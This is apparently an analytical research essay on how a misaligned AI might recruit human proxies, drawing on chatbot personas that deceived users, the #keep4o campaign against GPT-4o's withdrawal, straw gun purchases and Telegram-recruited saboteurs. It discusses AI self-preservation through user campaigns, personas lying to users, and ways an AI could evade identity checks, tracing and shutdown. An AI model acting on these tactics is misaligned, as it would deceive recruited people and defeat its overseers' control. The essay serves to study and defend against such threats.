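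A commenter under the post objected to the comparison with parasites, arguing that people who believe a sentient being is in trouble, and that posting strange texts will help it, are acting as kind people would. On this view, the question is why they believe it. Lopez agreed that many act out of altruism and curiosity, but thought that the personas also fed their sense of being special. The commenter seems right about what matters for recruitment, since an AI could recruit kind people by giving them a false reason to help, without having to override their will.

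It is much less clear that any AI wanted helpers. A model trained to please will develop whatever theme a user enjoys, and Lopez notes that some personas oppose the spiral talk because their users do. Lopez's best evidence for something more is that people with very different interests ended up posting about the same things, and that some were upset to find their supposedly private insights in other people's posts. But they were all talking to much the same model, which could produce similar text for each of them without having any goal. Seeds passed around online would make the texts even more alike. *Persona Parasitology*, a later post, says the talk of parasites had so far been mainly descriptive, and asks what it would predict.

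Lopez also searched for accounts that fitted a pattern, without a comparison group, so the search can't show how common such cases are or what caused them. Drug use, mental illness, brain injury and an interest in mysticism seemed to Lopez to be the strongest predictors, but the people affected included grandmothers, teenagers, homeless people and successful developers. Some were plainly unwell or lonely, and their wellbeing is a more urgent concern than whether somebody might use them.

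### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 at short notice. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored the old model for paying users. The restoration was temporary, and in early 2026 OpenAI announced that outside software would lose access to GPT-4o in February.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), one of several studies of the protest, combines a close reading of users' complaints with quantitative analysis and finds two main reasons for them. Some people had built their work around the model, and many had come to see it as a unique companion and grieved for it. On this analysis, these grievances became a protest largely because OpenAI had taken away users' choice. People have also campaigned for discontinued soft drinks and television series, so a campaign to save a model is not by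 itself evidence that the model instigated it.

*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares reactions across languages and cultures, warns of a later stage when so many people are attached to a system that regulators may have missed their chance to control it, and its maker may keep it running longer than is technically sensible. Such attachment would create a real difficulty for a company that discovers a fault in a popular model, whether or not the model did anything to cause it.

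*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) assesses the models instead of their users. Protesters had called GPT-4o's successors cold and robotic, but the title indicates that the study found no change in empathy. If that is right, people may have missed a familiar voice more than a kinder one, and a company couldn't prevent such attachments just by making its next model equally warm.

The longest record comes from *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which collected original posts with the hashtag from 1 August 2025 to 31 March 2026. It left out replies and reposts to capture people's own opinions, and it couldn't include posts that users had deleted or hidden. The collection can show what people complained about over those eight months, but not what the majority of users, who didn't post, thought or what any of the protesters would have done if GPT-4o had asked them for a favour.

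Lopez says GPT-4o "inspired" the campaign and suspects that this was not simply luck. The published studies give little support for any stronger claim. Users had their own reasons to ask for the return of a model they valued, and they did so openly and mostly lawfully. Even so, the protest got OpenAI to reverse the shutdown for a while. Later models can learn about it, so a misaligned one trying to stay in service would have a successful example to copy.

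### What volunteers have given

Posting is the least demanding form of help and by far the best documented. It takes some time and may be embarrassing. Lopez noticed that people kept posting even after moderators had repeatedly removed their messages, so for some of them the burden was more than trivial.

Gifts of money are rarer, and harder to interpret. Andreessen could easily spare $50,000, and most of those who sent tokens to Truth Terminal hoped to profit. An ordinary bot that asks strangers for help has poorer prospects. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the news site Futurism received more than a dozen begging emails in six weeks from agents on a platform called iLands. One agent, "Yun", had a profile picture of what looked like a child and wrote that looking for work was "a survival mechanic". It said it had been trying for two weeks to earn its first $20,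 and its paid listing had attracted no orders in 26 days. The emails disclosed in the subject line that an AI had sent them, which probably didn't help. A chatbot that had talked to someone every night for a year would presumably get more help from that person than a stranger's bot would, though nobody seems to have measured how much more.

Some people also lend their accounts to chatbots, at least on social media. By July 2025 some of the people in Lopez's cases no longer wrote or signed anything, and nearly every comment under their names came from the AI. They had in effect handed over their Reddit accounts without being paid, unlike the sellers AlgorithmWatch's reporters met. Ayrey went further and supplied an X account, a wallet and a foundation. But Lopez doesn't describe anyone who opened a bank account for a persona or showed a passport on its behalf. A person who lends a bank account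 risks prosecution and debt rather than the ban that Reddit might impose.

There is almost no evidence of people breaking the law because an AI needed it done. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, a forum post written with AI assistance, asserts that users sent death threats to OpenAI employees in the model's own words. Its account of the campaign gives no names or court cases to support this, and even if the threats were real, angry users may have thought of them first. Jaswant Singh Chail's plot against the Queen is better documented, but the plan was his own.

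Studies of posts can't show how far up this scale people would go. Researchers could have a companion chatbot ask its long-term users for a harmless but tedious favour, such as mailing a letter, and compare their responses with those of people who got the same request from an unfamiliar bot. This would at least measure willingness to act, separately from what people write when they are upset.

### Volunteers at an identity check

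If Reddit had required a personhood credential in 2025, nearly everyone in Lopez's cases could have got one, because they were real people who mostly used their own accounts. A rule favouring older accounts wouldn't have stopped them all either, since some of the accounts were created long before the personas appeared.

Schemes that rely on volunteers also lack the features that exposed the North Koreans. Volunteers need no wages, so there are no payments to trace, and no employer has a reason to complain. Someone buying accounts on RentAHuman has to post an advertisement that moderators can read, whereas a chatbot can ask for help in a private conversation with someone who already trusts it. Believers are also hard to buy off because they aren't helping for money.

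An AI might need only a few volunteers. Lopez puts ChatGPT's daily users at 190 million. If, for illustration, one in a million of them would do something serious for a persona they loved, there would be 190 such people, enough for a few errands. But the AI would have to recognise them among millions of separate chats, and a persona in one chat ordinarily can't see what is happening in another. It also couldn't choose where they lived or what they could do. With the one per cent chance of exposure assumed earlier for each helper, a scheme that used all 190 would have only about a 15 per cent chance of staying secret.

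Believers may well be worse than that at keeping secrets. The people Lopez found openly announced their personas, signed posts jointly with them and decorated the text with alchemical symbols, which Lopez found useful for spotting them. Moderators shut down many of the posts for their content and frequency, without needing to know who anyone was. An AI could ask for discretion, but people so proud of what they were doing might not keep quiet.

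Belief can also end suddenly. Lopez reports that people most often broke away after the AI told a lie too blatant to accept. A paid helper might keep working after such a lie, but a volunteer loses the only reason to continue and becomes a witness with saved conversations and a grievance. Families and friends who stay on good terms with the person may do more than any website check to help them break away sooner.

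The company that runs a model can act more directly by withdrawing it. The activity Lopez was following declined noticeably after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, and OpenAI did not need to identify any users to do this. Withdrawal would not work against a model running on someone's own computer, and spores exist so that a persona can move to another model. Withdrawing GPT-4o also caused considerable grief among people who had done nothing wrong.

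When a volunteer tries to buy something dangerous, the seller can still ask what it is for. A believer might say that an AI asked for it, and the seller should then refuse the sale, but a believer who has promised to keep the AI's involvement secret will say the purchase is personal.

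## Straw purchases of firearms

In a straw purchase, a person buys a gun for someone else while telling the dealer that they are the real buyer, which is a federal crime in the United States. Often the other person has a criminal record and would fail the background check, so a buyer with a clean record goes through it instead. Police, prosecutors and researchers have dealt with the practice for decades, and some of their attempts to reduce it have produced measurable results.

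### What the background check covers

A licensed dealer who sells a gun to a private buyer has to complete Form 4473, the Firearms Transaction Record. The Federal Register (2026) describes the steps. The dealer records the gun's details, and the buyer shows photo ID and answers questions about anything that would bar them from having a gun, such as a felony conviction. If the answers reveal no bar, the dealer contacts the FBI's National Instant Criminal Background Check System or a state agency that does the same job. Between 2022 and 2024, 91 per cent of sales got an instant answer.

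The dealer's background check covers only whether the person at the counter may have a gun, so a buyer with a clean record passes even when buying for someone else. Only the purchase form addresses that possibility. The buyer must state on it whether they are the "actual transferee/buyer", and the dealer usually has only the buyer's word for the answer.

The form explains the question with invented customers. If Mr Jones buys a gun for Mr Smith with Mr Smith's money, Mr Jones is not the actual buyer, even if Mr Smith could legally own the gun. If Mr Brown buys a gun with his own money as a present for Mr Black, he is the actual buyer. Parents may also buy for their young children, and someone who is only collecting a repaired gun for its owner can skip the question. These details come from a proposed rule by the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces federal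 gun laws, reposted as Bureauify's *Firearms Transactions and Straw Purchases* (2026).

Parsons (2026), in *How One ATF Proposal Could Supercharge Straw Purchasing*, describes a typical case. In December 2021, Melissa Hutchinson went to a pawnshop in Toledo, Ohio, with her husband Richard to redeem a Glock pistol she had pawned. She stated on the form that the gun was for herself and passed the background check. Video showed her handing the box to Richard before they left in separate cars. A month later she bought a shotgun and did the same. Richard had a robbery conviction and could not legally have either gun. The background check correctly cleared Melissa both times, and it took a pawnshop employee to suspect that something was wrong. The employee reported the couple to ATF a week after the second sale, and they eventually pleaded guilty to several charges.

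### Abramski and the 2022 offence

Until 1994, ATF counted a sale as a straw purchase only if the law barred the real buyer from having a gun. It then began to count any sale in which the purchaser lied about who the real buyer was.

Bruce Abramski bought a handgun for his uncle, who could legally have bought it himself, and was convicted of falsely stating on the purchase form that he was the true buyer. In *Abramski v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction 5–4. The majority reasoned that the lie was material to the sale's legality because the dealer could not lawfully have sold him the gun knowing he wasn't the true buyer. Such lies also keep the real buyer out of the background check and mislead anyone who later tries to trace the gun. After *Abramski*, prosecutors must prove that the person who signed the form lied, but they no longer need to prove anything about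 the real buyer's record.

In 2022 Congress added a separate offence, section 932 of the federal criminal code. It applies to anyone who buys a gun for someone they know, or have reasonable cause to believe, is barred from having one or plans to use it in a felony, terrorism or drug trafficking. It also covers buying for someone who plans to pass the gun on to such a person. The older offences depend on a lie to a licensed dealer, but this one also applies to private sales. Training slides from NSSF, the gun industry's trade association, give the usual maximum as 15 years in prison.

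ATF's 2026 proposal would restate these rules and exempt purchases for a spouse, unless either spouse is barred from having guns. ATF reasons that if two people live together and may both own guns, it doesn't matter which of them fills in the form. Everytown (2026), a gun-control group, objects that dealers wouldn't know when a spouse was barred, and Parsons uses the Hutchinsons as an example. ATF is probably right that most of these purchases are harmless. But the exemption would depend on the absent spouse's record, which the background check doesn't cover.

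### Counting cases and counting guns

The best figures on how common straw purchasing is come from ATF's *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment*, which surveyed agents about almost 10,000 closed trafficking investigations begun between 2017 and 2021, before the 2022 offence was created. A later volume, *Firearm Trafficking Investigations Updates and New Analysis*, reports that 3,305 cases involved a straw purchaser or a ring of them. That is 39.5 per cent of the cases where agents could tell how the guns had reached the illegal market. Only unlicensed dealing by private individuals was more common, at 40.7 per cent.

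Straw-purchase cases involved 37,749 of the nearly 230,000 guns that agents documented, or roughly a sixth. This is well below their 39.5 per cent share of cases because cases vary greatly in size. Straw-purchase cases averaged 11.4 guns, compared with 29.5 across all cases, and 55 cases, fewer than one in a hundred, accounted for 59 per cent of the guns. The share of guns supplied by straw purchasers is approximate, since one case can involve several kinds of trafficking.

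Straw purchases may also make up a larger share of the cases ATF opens than of all trafficking, because they leave more evidence. The buyer signs a form that the dealer keeps, and a gun recovered at a crime scene can lead police to that form, whereas someone who buys a stolen gun in a car park leaves no such record.

Straw purchases do serious harm. Agents linked trafficked guns to a shooting in 24 per cent of straw-purchase cases with usable data, compared with 15 per cent of trafficking cases overall. Of the women ATF identified as traffickers, 72 per cent were straw purchasers. About 37 per cent of all traffickers whose background agents described had no known criminal activity, which makes a person useful as a proxy.

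### Testing the sellers

Sorenson and Vittes (2003), in *Buying a handgun for someone else*, telephoned 120 handgun dealers, six in each of 20 large American cities. They randomly assigned each dealer a male or female caller and one of three reasons for wanting a handgun: for personal use, as a gift for a girlfriend or boyfriend, or for a girlfriend or boyfriend "because s/he needs it". They found that 87.5 per cent of dealers were willing to sell a handgun for personal use and 70.8 per cent were willing to sell one as a gift. The third sale would have been illegal, but 52.5 per cent were still willing to make it.

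The callers did not buy any guns, and a dealer who agreed on the phone might have refused once the customer had to fill in the form. Some dealers may also have taken "needs it" to mean that the gun was a gift. Only 40 dealers heard the third story, so the true figure among similar dealers could plausibly be from about 37 to 68 per cent. The study is also more than 20 years old. But these callers volunteered that the gun was for someone else, which a real proxy would have good reason to hide.

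Dealers notice some attempts. HealthDay's *Survey Finds Illegal Firearm Purchases, Thefts Are Common* describes a 2011 survey by Garen Wintemute in which licensed sellers reported that people often tried to buy guns illegally. Only 36.9 per cent of the 1,601 sellers he contacted replied, and careful sellers may have been more likely to reply.

In 1998, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chicago Sues Gun Makers and Sellers*, Chicago police tested gun dealers by posing as gang members, bikers and soldiers of fortune. The officers bought scores of guns from a dozen suburban shops, making it clear that they meant to use them in Chicago, for example to settle a score. The city filed a $433 million lawsuit, CBS News reported, and several of the dealers were later prosecuted. Even a dozen shops can matter, because about 1 per cent of licensed dealers sell most of the guns that police recover in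 crimes, as Webster (2003) notes.

Webster and colleagues (2006), in *Effects of undercover police stings of gun dealers*, counted the guns that police recovered from crimes within a year of their sale by a shop. They compared the trends before and after the stings and lawsuits in Chicago, Detroit and Gary, Indiana, with those in cities that had none. In Chicago, the flow of these new guns fell abruptly by 46.4 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 30.5 to 58.6). It declined gradually in Detroit and did not change significantly in Gary. The comparison cities showed no change at the time of the drops in Chicago and Detroit. Recommendations from Johns Hopkins University, where Webster works, give a 62 per cent drop for new guns from Illinois dealers, whom the Chicago operation had targeted most directly.

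Chicago is the only clear success among the three cities. The stings there came with lawsuits, prosecutions and heavy news coverage, so the study can't show which of these made dealers more careful. It also counted only new guns, so if some criminals switched to older or stolen ones, as they may have, the total supply fell by less than 46 per cent. Because the officers had made their intentions obvious, the result mainly suggests that pressure can stop dealers from ignoring blatant signs. Dealers would find it harder to detect a straw buyer who is polite and has a clean record and a plausible story.

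Lawsuits can also reach sellers who stay in business while their customers are prosecuted. Everytown Law's *Chicago Sues Westforth Sports for Selling Hundreds of Guns to Straw Purchasers* describes an Indiana shop linked to more than 850 guns recovered in Chicago. Its customers had faced more than 40 federal prosecutions for illegal purchases, but the shop did not announce that it would close until after the city sued. Everytown Law represents Chicago in the case, so this is one side's account, but it suggests that a shop can keep selling to new straw buyers after many earlier ones have been prosecuted.

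### Repeat purchases and purchase licences

Dealers must tell ATF when one person buys two or more handguns within five business days. Everytown's *The Supply Side of Violence* describes a buyer who bought about 23 nearly identical Glock pistols from one Mississippi dealer in five transactions in 2022, for a group that moved guns to Chicago. At least one of those transactions must have required a report. But the report comes after the sale, so it can help investigators find a trafficking ring but can't stop the purchase. A proxy who buys only one gun doesn't trigger a report, and investigators need other methods to link purchases by different proxies.

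Some states require a licence or permit to buy a handgun. A proxy with a clean record can get the permit, but has to apply to the authorities. That takes time and gives a reluctant girlfriend, for instance, a chance to change her mind.

ATF's tracing data is consistent with strict rules pushing buyers elsewhere. Between 2019 and 2023, police in the District of Columbia and seven eastern states recovered 57,282 crime guns that had come from six states between Pennsylvania and Florida. The receiving states include New York, New Jersey and Connecticut, which all require a licence or permit to buy a handgun. This is weak evidence for licensing, since the states differ in many other ways and the count includes guns later stolen from honest buyers. It does show that guns cross state lines easily, so a licence requirement in one state does little to stop a proxy who buys in another.

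### Weighing the fee against the risk

A proxy who cares only about money will accept the job if

*F* > *p* × *C*

where *F* is the fee, *p* is the chance of punishment and *C* is what the punishment would cost the proxy. ATF's assessment gives some basis for estimating *p*. In the investigations it covers, agents identified 12,416 traffickers and 9,578 end users, the people who ended up with the guns. They referred 5,826 people for prosecution. Of these, 4,306 were indicted, 3,978 were convicted and at least 2,933 went to prison, most often for between one and 24 months.

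If everyone imprisoned had been a trafficker, about 24 per cent of the identified traffickers would have gone to prison. But many of those imprisoned were end users, and dividing the number imprisoned by the total of traffickers and end users gives 13 per cent. The risk might be lower still for a straw purchaser without a criminal record. The table uses 24 per cent, which makes the deterrent look as strong as these figures allow.

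The chance that anyone investigates a given purchase is much harder to estimate. In a February report, Everytown (2026) estimated that 1.27 million guns will have been trafficked between 2017 and the end of 2026. If the rate is steady, ATF's agents documented roughly one in three of the guns trafficked during the years they studied. The chance that anyone investigates a single careful purchase could be far lower. The table shows the fee at which a straw buyer breaks even, using two invented values for the cost of prison.

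| Chance of investigation | Chance of prison | Fee needed if prison costs $50,000 | Fee needed if prison costs $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.24% | $120 | $480 |
| 1 in 10 | 2.4% | $1,200 | $4,800 |
| 1 in 3 | 8% | $4,000 | $16,000 |

In this simple model, making investigation ten times as likely raises the fee as much as making punishment ten times as severe. More investigation probably works better in practice, because a 15-year maximum does little to deter someone who doesn't expect to get caught. Punishment also comes slowly, so a person who needs rent money this week may give it little weight. TRAC, which compiles federal enforcement data, reports that ATF cases that ended in a sentence or an acquittal in July 2025 had taken an average of 507 days from referral.

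The model leaves out conscience, shame and the lasting damage of a criminal record, which should all raise the fee people ask for. It also leaves out love and fear, which can lead people to help for free. Nothing in Parsons's account suggests that Melissa Hutchinson charged her husband a fee.

An AI with money could afford even the highest fee in the table. As with rented credentials, the cost would mainly limit an AI that needed many proxies or had little money.

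### If the real buyer were an AI

A background check on the buyer would fail against an AI as it does against a felon, because either can send a proxy who passes. Richard Hutchinson was convicted along with his wife, so a felon who uses a proxy risks prison too. But an AI can't go to prison, so the law would deter only the human helper.

It is also unclear whether section 932 would apply, because it concerns buying for another "person" and a court might decide that an AI isn't one. The older offence looks more useful because, after *Abramski*, a helper who claimed to be the actual buyer while buying with an AI's money and on its instructions would probably be making a false statement that mattered to the sale, whatever the AI's legal status.

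Seller vigilance would only partly carry over to purchases made for an AI. The Hutchinsons came to the shop together, but an AI would never stand next to its proxy. Sellers could still notice a nervous customer, an odd story or a fifth identical order, but they would have fewer chances to do so if more sales took place remotely. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump Administration’s Proposed Changes to Remote Firearm Purchases and Transfers* describes a 2026 proposal to loosen the limits on sales where the buyer doesn't come to the shop. Stings would carry over better, because police or regulators could send decoy buyers to the sellers of any dangerous product and punish sellers who ignored obvious warning signs, without having to find an AI first.

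Police can trace a gun only after they recover it, and by then it may already have been used. ATF's assessment covers 19,674 recovered guns with enough information to start a trace, and investigators traced 63 per cent of them to the last known purchaser. Among the guns for which they could work out the time between sale and recovery, 39 per cent were recovered less than a year after the sale. A trace to a straw purchaser gives police someone to question, and that person can often name a boyfriend, a cousin or a gang member. Someone who had worked for an AI might be able to give them only messages and a payment record. For a product that could kill thousands of people, tracing after an attack would be too late, so the seller would need to ask about its purpose before the sale.

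A penalty for lying does not deter deceived helpers, because they think they are telling the truth. But Form 4473 can correct their mistake. Someone who has agreed to buy a gun for a friendly employer they have met only online will read, before signing, that a person buying a gun on someone else's behalf is not the actual buyer. They can learn this without discovering that the employer is an AI, or even suspecting the employer of anything. They can then leave, or sign knowing that they are lying and could be punished.

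The wording of the form therefore matters. When ATF proposed a shorter version in 2026, Everytown argued in its comments that the change would make buyers less aware of the legal restrictions and make it harder for prosecutors to convict those who lied. Most purchases of other goods come with no such warning. For example, a courier who collects laboratory supplies for an online employer usually just signs for the delivery.

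## Saboteurs recruited over Telegram

Since 2022, people across Europe have set fires, vandalised buildings and sent dangerous parcels for employers they knew only as names on Telegram, a messaging app. European governments attribute many of these attacks to Russian intelligence services, which Russia denies. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, European countries expelled about half of the Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover. Russian officers carried out 64 per cent of incidents before 2022 and have carried out fewer than one in 10 since 2024, according to figures from the intelligence firm Dragonfly reported in *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (Cole, 2026).

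Unlike most straw buyers of guns, saboteurs recruited over Telegram often can't name the person they acted for, because that person found them online and never met them. An AI would have to recruit the same way, so these cases are the best evidence on how often helpers talk and how much it matters when they do.

### Counting the attacks

Published incident totals differ mainly because the groups counting them require different amounts of evidence. The Associated Press (AP) includes an incident only when Western officials link it to Russia, its proxies or its ally Belarus (AP story in Insurance Journal, 2025). Its database held 145 incidents by December 2025 (Taipei Times, 2025). The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a Dutch research institute, and the think tank GLOBSEC count incidents that authorities or news media have directly attributed to Russia (ICCT, *In the Media*,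 2026). They had found 151 by February 2026. Dragonfly counts more than 800 because it includes anything "potentially linked" to Russia, even stray military drones.

The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026) reports that the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) found 16 per cent more Russian sabotage in Europe in the year to September 2026 than in the year before. IISS includes both suspected and confirmed sabotage, according to StratNews Global's *Russia’s expanding sabotage threatens Europe*. Arson attacks rose from seven to 14, and from 7 to 16 per cent of everything IISS recorded, so the overall total must have fallen from about 100 incidents to about 90. This fits IISS's finding that Russian intelligence activity as a whole declined.

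Counts of recent sabotage tend to rise later. Small Wars Journal (2025) cites a count of only four acts of sabotage or attempted sabotage in the first half of 2025, and suggests that Western countermeasures explain part of the drop. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) has since added eight incidents from early 2025 to its own list. Many cases become public only when an investigation ends, so some of the apparent drop may have been due to delayed disclosure.

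Arrests vary greatly by region. Between January 2022 and August 2026, Dragonfly counted 89 arrests across 100 incidents in the Baltic states, and 69 across 210 in Germany, France and the UK. Finland and Bulgaria had 24 incidents each and made no arrests. Cole reports that drone, ship and cyber incidents have not led to arrests, and that some authorities pursue suspects more actively than others. Since one fire can lead to half a dozen arrests, these figures don't show what share of incidents the police solved.

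### A warehouse in Leyton

In June 2023 Dylan Earl, a young drug dealer in Leicester, joined a pro-Russian Telegram channel that had 47 other members. The channel promoted the Wagner Group, a mercenary organisation that the Russian leadership was bringing under its direct control. Earl was soon in touch with two accounts, Privet Bot and Lucky Strike, and the offer of money for "missions" tempted him. The judge's sentencing remarks in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025) describe what followed.

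On 20 March 2024 Earl offered a mission to a contact, Jake Reeves, who recruited his friend Nii Mensah. Mensah invited Jakeem Rose and Ugnius Asmena, and Asmena found a driver he knew through his mother. That night they set fire to a warehouse in Leyton, east London, which handled humanitarian aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. The fire caused about £1.3 million of damage and forced people out of nearby flats. Wagner had recruited only Earl online, and friends and acquaintances recruited the others within hours.

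Reeves told a probation officer that he was to receive £8,000, and that someone online had described the target as a "bad person". Mensah said Reeves had offered him £20,000. The two figures are hard to reconcile, and both men gave their accounts before being sentenced. Earl said he received €5,000 in cryptocurrency. The people directing him had complained that the job was clumsy and apparently refused to pay the full fee. The judge found no evidence that Mensah was ever paid.

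Only Earl knew at the time that the job was for Russia. Reeves found out afterwards but kept discussing a second mission, to kidnap a Russian dissident and attack his restaurant and wine shop in Mayfair. The judge accepted that Reeves may have been trying to trick Earl into paying him what he felt he was owed. But Reeves also recruited Mensah again, and Mensah was willing to consider more work after he learned the background. If an AI's helpers were as keen on the money, telling them who they worked for might not make them stop.

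Police arrested Earl three weeks after the fire, Reeves and Mensah the following week, and Rose and Asmena in August. The arrests ended the Mayfair plot. In October 2025 the judge sentenced Earl to 17 years in custody, Reeves to 12, and the three men who had gone to the warehouse to between seven and nine. She noted that "no Russian national was exposed to discovery or capture".

### "El Money"

In the second case, the principal stayed hidden even after a full trial. In May 2025 Roman Lavrynovych, a 21-year-old Ukrainian in London, set fire to a car and the front doors of two houses on the instructions of a Telegram contact he had saved as "EL Money". Keir Starmer, the prime minister, had once owned the car and still owned one of the houses, where members of his family were asleep. According to the Central Criminal Court's *Sentencing Remarks R v Lavrynovych Ors* (2026), Lavrynovych neither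 knew nor cared whose car it was. He had no criminal record, could not always afford enough food, and wanted to send money to his father in Ukraine for medical treatment. He had done smaller jobs for the same contact before.

A friend, Stanislav Carpiuc, had recruited a man called Petro Pochynok to help with the first fire without telling him what the job was. Lavrynovych handed Pochynok a phone to film the burning car as proof for El Money. Pochynok filmed for two seconds, put the phone down and ran off. El Money sent Lavrynovych back the next day to film more, but the car was gone. Lavrynovych was never paid for the fire, but he accepted the next two jobs.

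Detectives arrested Lavrynovych the day after the last fire. They caught Carpiuc four days later in a departure lounge at Luton Airport, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Two men convicted of conspiracy to commit arson* (2026). In June 2026 the judge sentenced the two men to seven and two years in prison. The jury acquitted Pochynok.

El Money wrote in Russian, but the court made no finding about who he was or who he worked for. The judge told Lavrynovych only that El Money had used him to advance "some agenda or cause of which you knew nothing". The police had the messages, the phones and the men who received the instructions, but that wasn't enough to establish in court who gave them.

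### What recruits knew

ICCT and GLOBSEC have identified 172 perpetrators, about 95 per cent of whom had no formal ties to Russian intelligence. Money was the most important motive. Recruiters often began with a simple task for a very small sum, then raised the risk and the pay. Many who travelled abroad for an attack received only a few hundred euros. Eleven recruits were under 18, and some recruiters presented tasks to young people as a game.

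Only 26 of the 172 clearly supported the Kremlin, and all but one of those knew they were working for Russian intelligence. ICCT gives Earl's group as an example of these supporters, but that doesn't fit the court's findings. The judge thought Earl's support for Russia might have been role play and found that his main motive was greed, and the others in the group did not know Russia was involved when they set the fire. The number of supporters may therefore be lower than 26.

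Recruiters also lied about who they were. After one arson attempt failed, Russian handlers offered a reward in a white supremacist Telegram group, falsely claiming that people of colour lived in the targeted house. On other channels, recruiters posed as British right-wing extremists and offered £100 for videos of vandalism against mosques. An AI could similarly invent a cause for each audience, and the sympathisers it recruited would believe they were helping a movement that was not actually involved.

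English law doesn't fully excuse helpers for not knowing who is behind a job. The Leyton judge ruled that the fire had a terrorist connection, which increases a sentence, and she applied this even to the men who knew nothing about Russia. She compared them to a burglar who agrees to steal a locked case and accepts the risk of what might be inside. This gives helpers some reason to ask questions. But the ruling depended on the political purpose behind the fire, and an AI acting only to get money or computers might not have one. A separate rule increases sentences for crimes on behalf of a foreign power, but it applies only if the offender knew or should have known of that connection, and an AI is not a foreign power.

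### Talk and arrests

The Leyton plotters talked a lot about their work. Earl told online contacts that he worked for a private military company. Three days before the fire, he sent part of the warehouse's postcode to Ashton Evans, who bought cocaine from him. Reeves boasted to a close friend about the jobs he could get from Wagner.

The judge's remarks mention nobody who took this information to the police. Evans offered to arrange the Mayfair attack for £25,000, and later received a prison sentence for failing to report what he knew and for dealing drugs. Pochynok wanted no part in burning the car, but he doesn't seem to have reported it, since police arrested him as a suspect 11 days later. The objection that helpers talk is right, but the people they tell may not go to the police, because they may be friends of the criminal or have crimes of their own to hide.

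Physical and digital traces did more to expose the saboteurs. Detectives connected Lavrynovych to the fires through security camera footage, then found El Money's instructions on Telegram. Earl knew to delete messages and told Evans to do the same, but investigators still recovered many.

Earlier sections assumed, for illustration, that each helper had a one per cent chance of exposing a scheme. The risk looks far higher for arson. If one job in three led to an arrest, roughly Dragonfly's ratio for Germany, France and the UK, the chance of completing 10 jobs without an arrest would be about 2 per cent (⅔ to the power of 10). The ratio is rough because some incidents produce several arrests and others, such as drone flights, produce none. The best-documented recruits are the ones who got caught. German authorities rarely identified the perpetrators of the 320 suspected sabotage attempts they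 recorded in 2025, so more careful helpers may be missing from the record.

Arresting the people who carry out sabotage doesn't necessarily lead to the arrest of those who organize it. *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, describes a Cuban-born dance instructor living in Russia who recruited at least a dozen people for sabotage in four EU countries in 2024. European police can't easily arrest someone there. Intermediaries elsewhere are less safe from arrest. The Insider reports that Turkey detained 85 gang members in October 2026 over an arson attack on a satellite station in Poland.

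Poor work may be a bigger problem for Russia. Recruits have filmed badly, failed to start fires and annoyed their employers. *How Low-Skill Russian Sabotage Drives High-Stakes Outcomes*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, warns that amateurs could also cause unintended escalation. According to IISS, the campaign has not significantly reduced military aid to Ukraine. Cheap recruits can damage a warehouse, but an AI would need someone much more competent to look after its servers for a year.

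### Checks on people with real documents

Proof of personhood on Telegram would not have excluded Earl, Reeves or Lavrynovych, because all three were real people who could have shown real documents. About half of the perpetrators in ICCT's data had travelled to the country they attacked, and any passport check at the border would have identified them without revealing why they had come.

Checking recruiters' identities would have done little to stop Russia, because a state can supply real people and issue them genuine passports. An AI would have to borrow somebody's account, but one might be enough, as on RentAHuman. For example, the account Privet Bot was the contact for at least eight recruitment advertisements on Grey Zone, a Telegram channel with more than 500,000 subscribers. The recruits showed little interest in who was hiring them, and Earl wasn't put off by an account with "Bot"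 in its name.

Those advertisements were public, so a moderator could have removed them without identifying anyone, but moderation would not reach Telegram's encrypted "secret chats", where a recruiter can continue the conversation. ICDS (2025), an Estonian think tank, says Telegram accounts for the vast majority of online recruitment but falls under lighter EU rules because regulators don't yet class it as a large platform. ICDS recommends campaigns that explain how severe the punishment for an apparently petty crime can be. British police also warn that recruits don't get paid as promised, which may work better on people motivated by money, though an AI that always paid on time would weaken that warning.

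Parcels are a harder case because the person who hands one over may be entirely deceived. Prosecutors charged at least 20 people in Lithuania and Poland over a plot to send incendiary parcels, according to The Moscow Times (2026). IISS notes that some recruits may not know what is in the packages they carry. Like the courier at the depot, they would pass an identity check. Inspecting the contents is more useful, but it can miss a parcel sent only to test a route, which needn't contain anything dangerous. The Jerusalem Post's *German court convicts Ukrainian man over Russian parcel bomb plot* reports that the man was convicted in August 2026 over shipments that Russian organisers had used to scout for future sabotage.

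### A principal with more to lose

Russia loses little when its recruits are caught, because governments already blame it for the attacks and another conviction in London doesn't threaten its existence. A misaligned AI might be shut down entirely if one helper's phone led investigators to the servers it ran on. It would also lack some of Russia's ways of finding people, such as prison contacts and old acquaintances in occupied Ukraine.

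But Russia wants its attacks to frighten people, so it chooses jobs that attract attention. Sixty firefighters went to the Leyton warehouse, and counter-terrorism detectives took over the investigation into the fires in north London. The arrest figures are therefore weak evidence of how often people would get caught running errands for an AI that attract little attention.

An AI could also be a better recruiter, because it could talk to thousands of candidates at once and drop those who seemed careless. El Money wrote in Russian to the men he hired, who otherwise used Ukrainian, and this was one of the few clues to where he came from. A language model could have written to them in Ukrainian.

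## Finding one employer behind many helpers

People who work for the same hidden employer may each pass an identity check, but they tend to have things in common, such as the account that pays them, the instructions they receive or the evening on which they act. Network-level detection means finding coordinated activity from links among accounts, payments, devices and messages, rather than from any single account. It could expose human helpers even if none of them fails a check.

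These links are hard to see from inside one company. *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (2024) estimates that a country the size of Australia has about 10,000 businesses that report to its financial intelligence agency, including banks, casinos and law firms. Each sees mainly its own customers. Several employers had Christina Chapman's address on file, for example, but none could see that the others had it.

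### From payments to clusters

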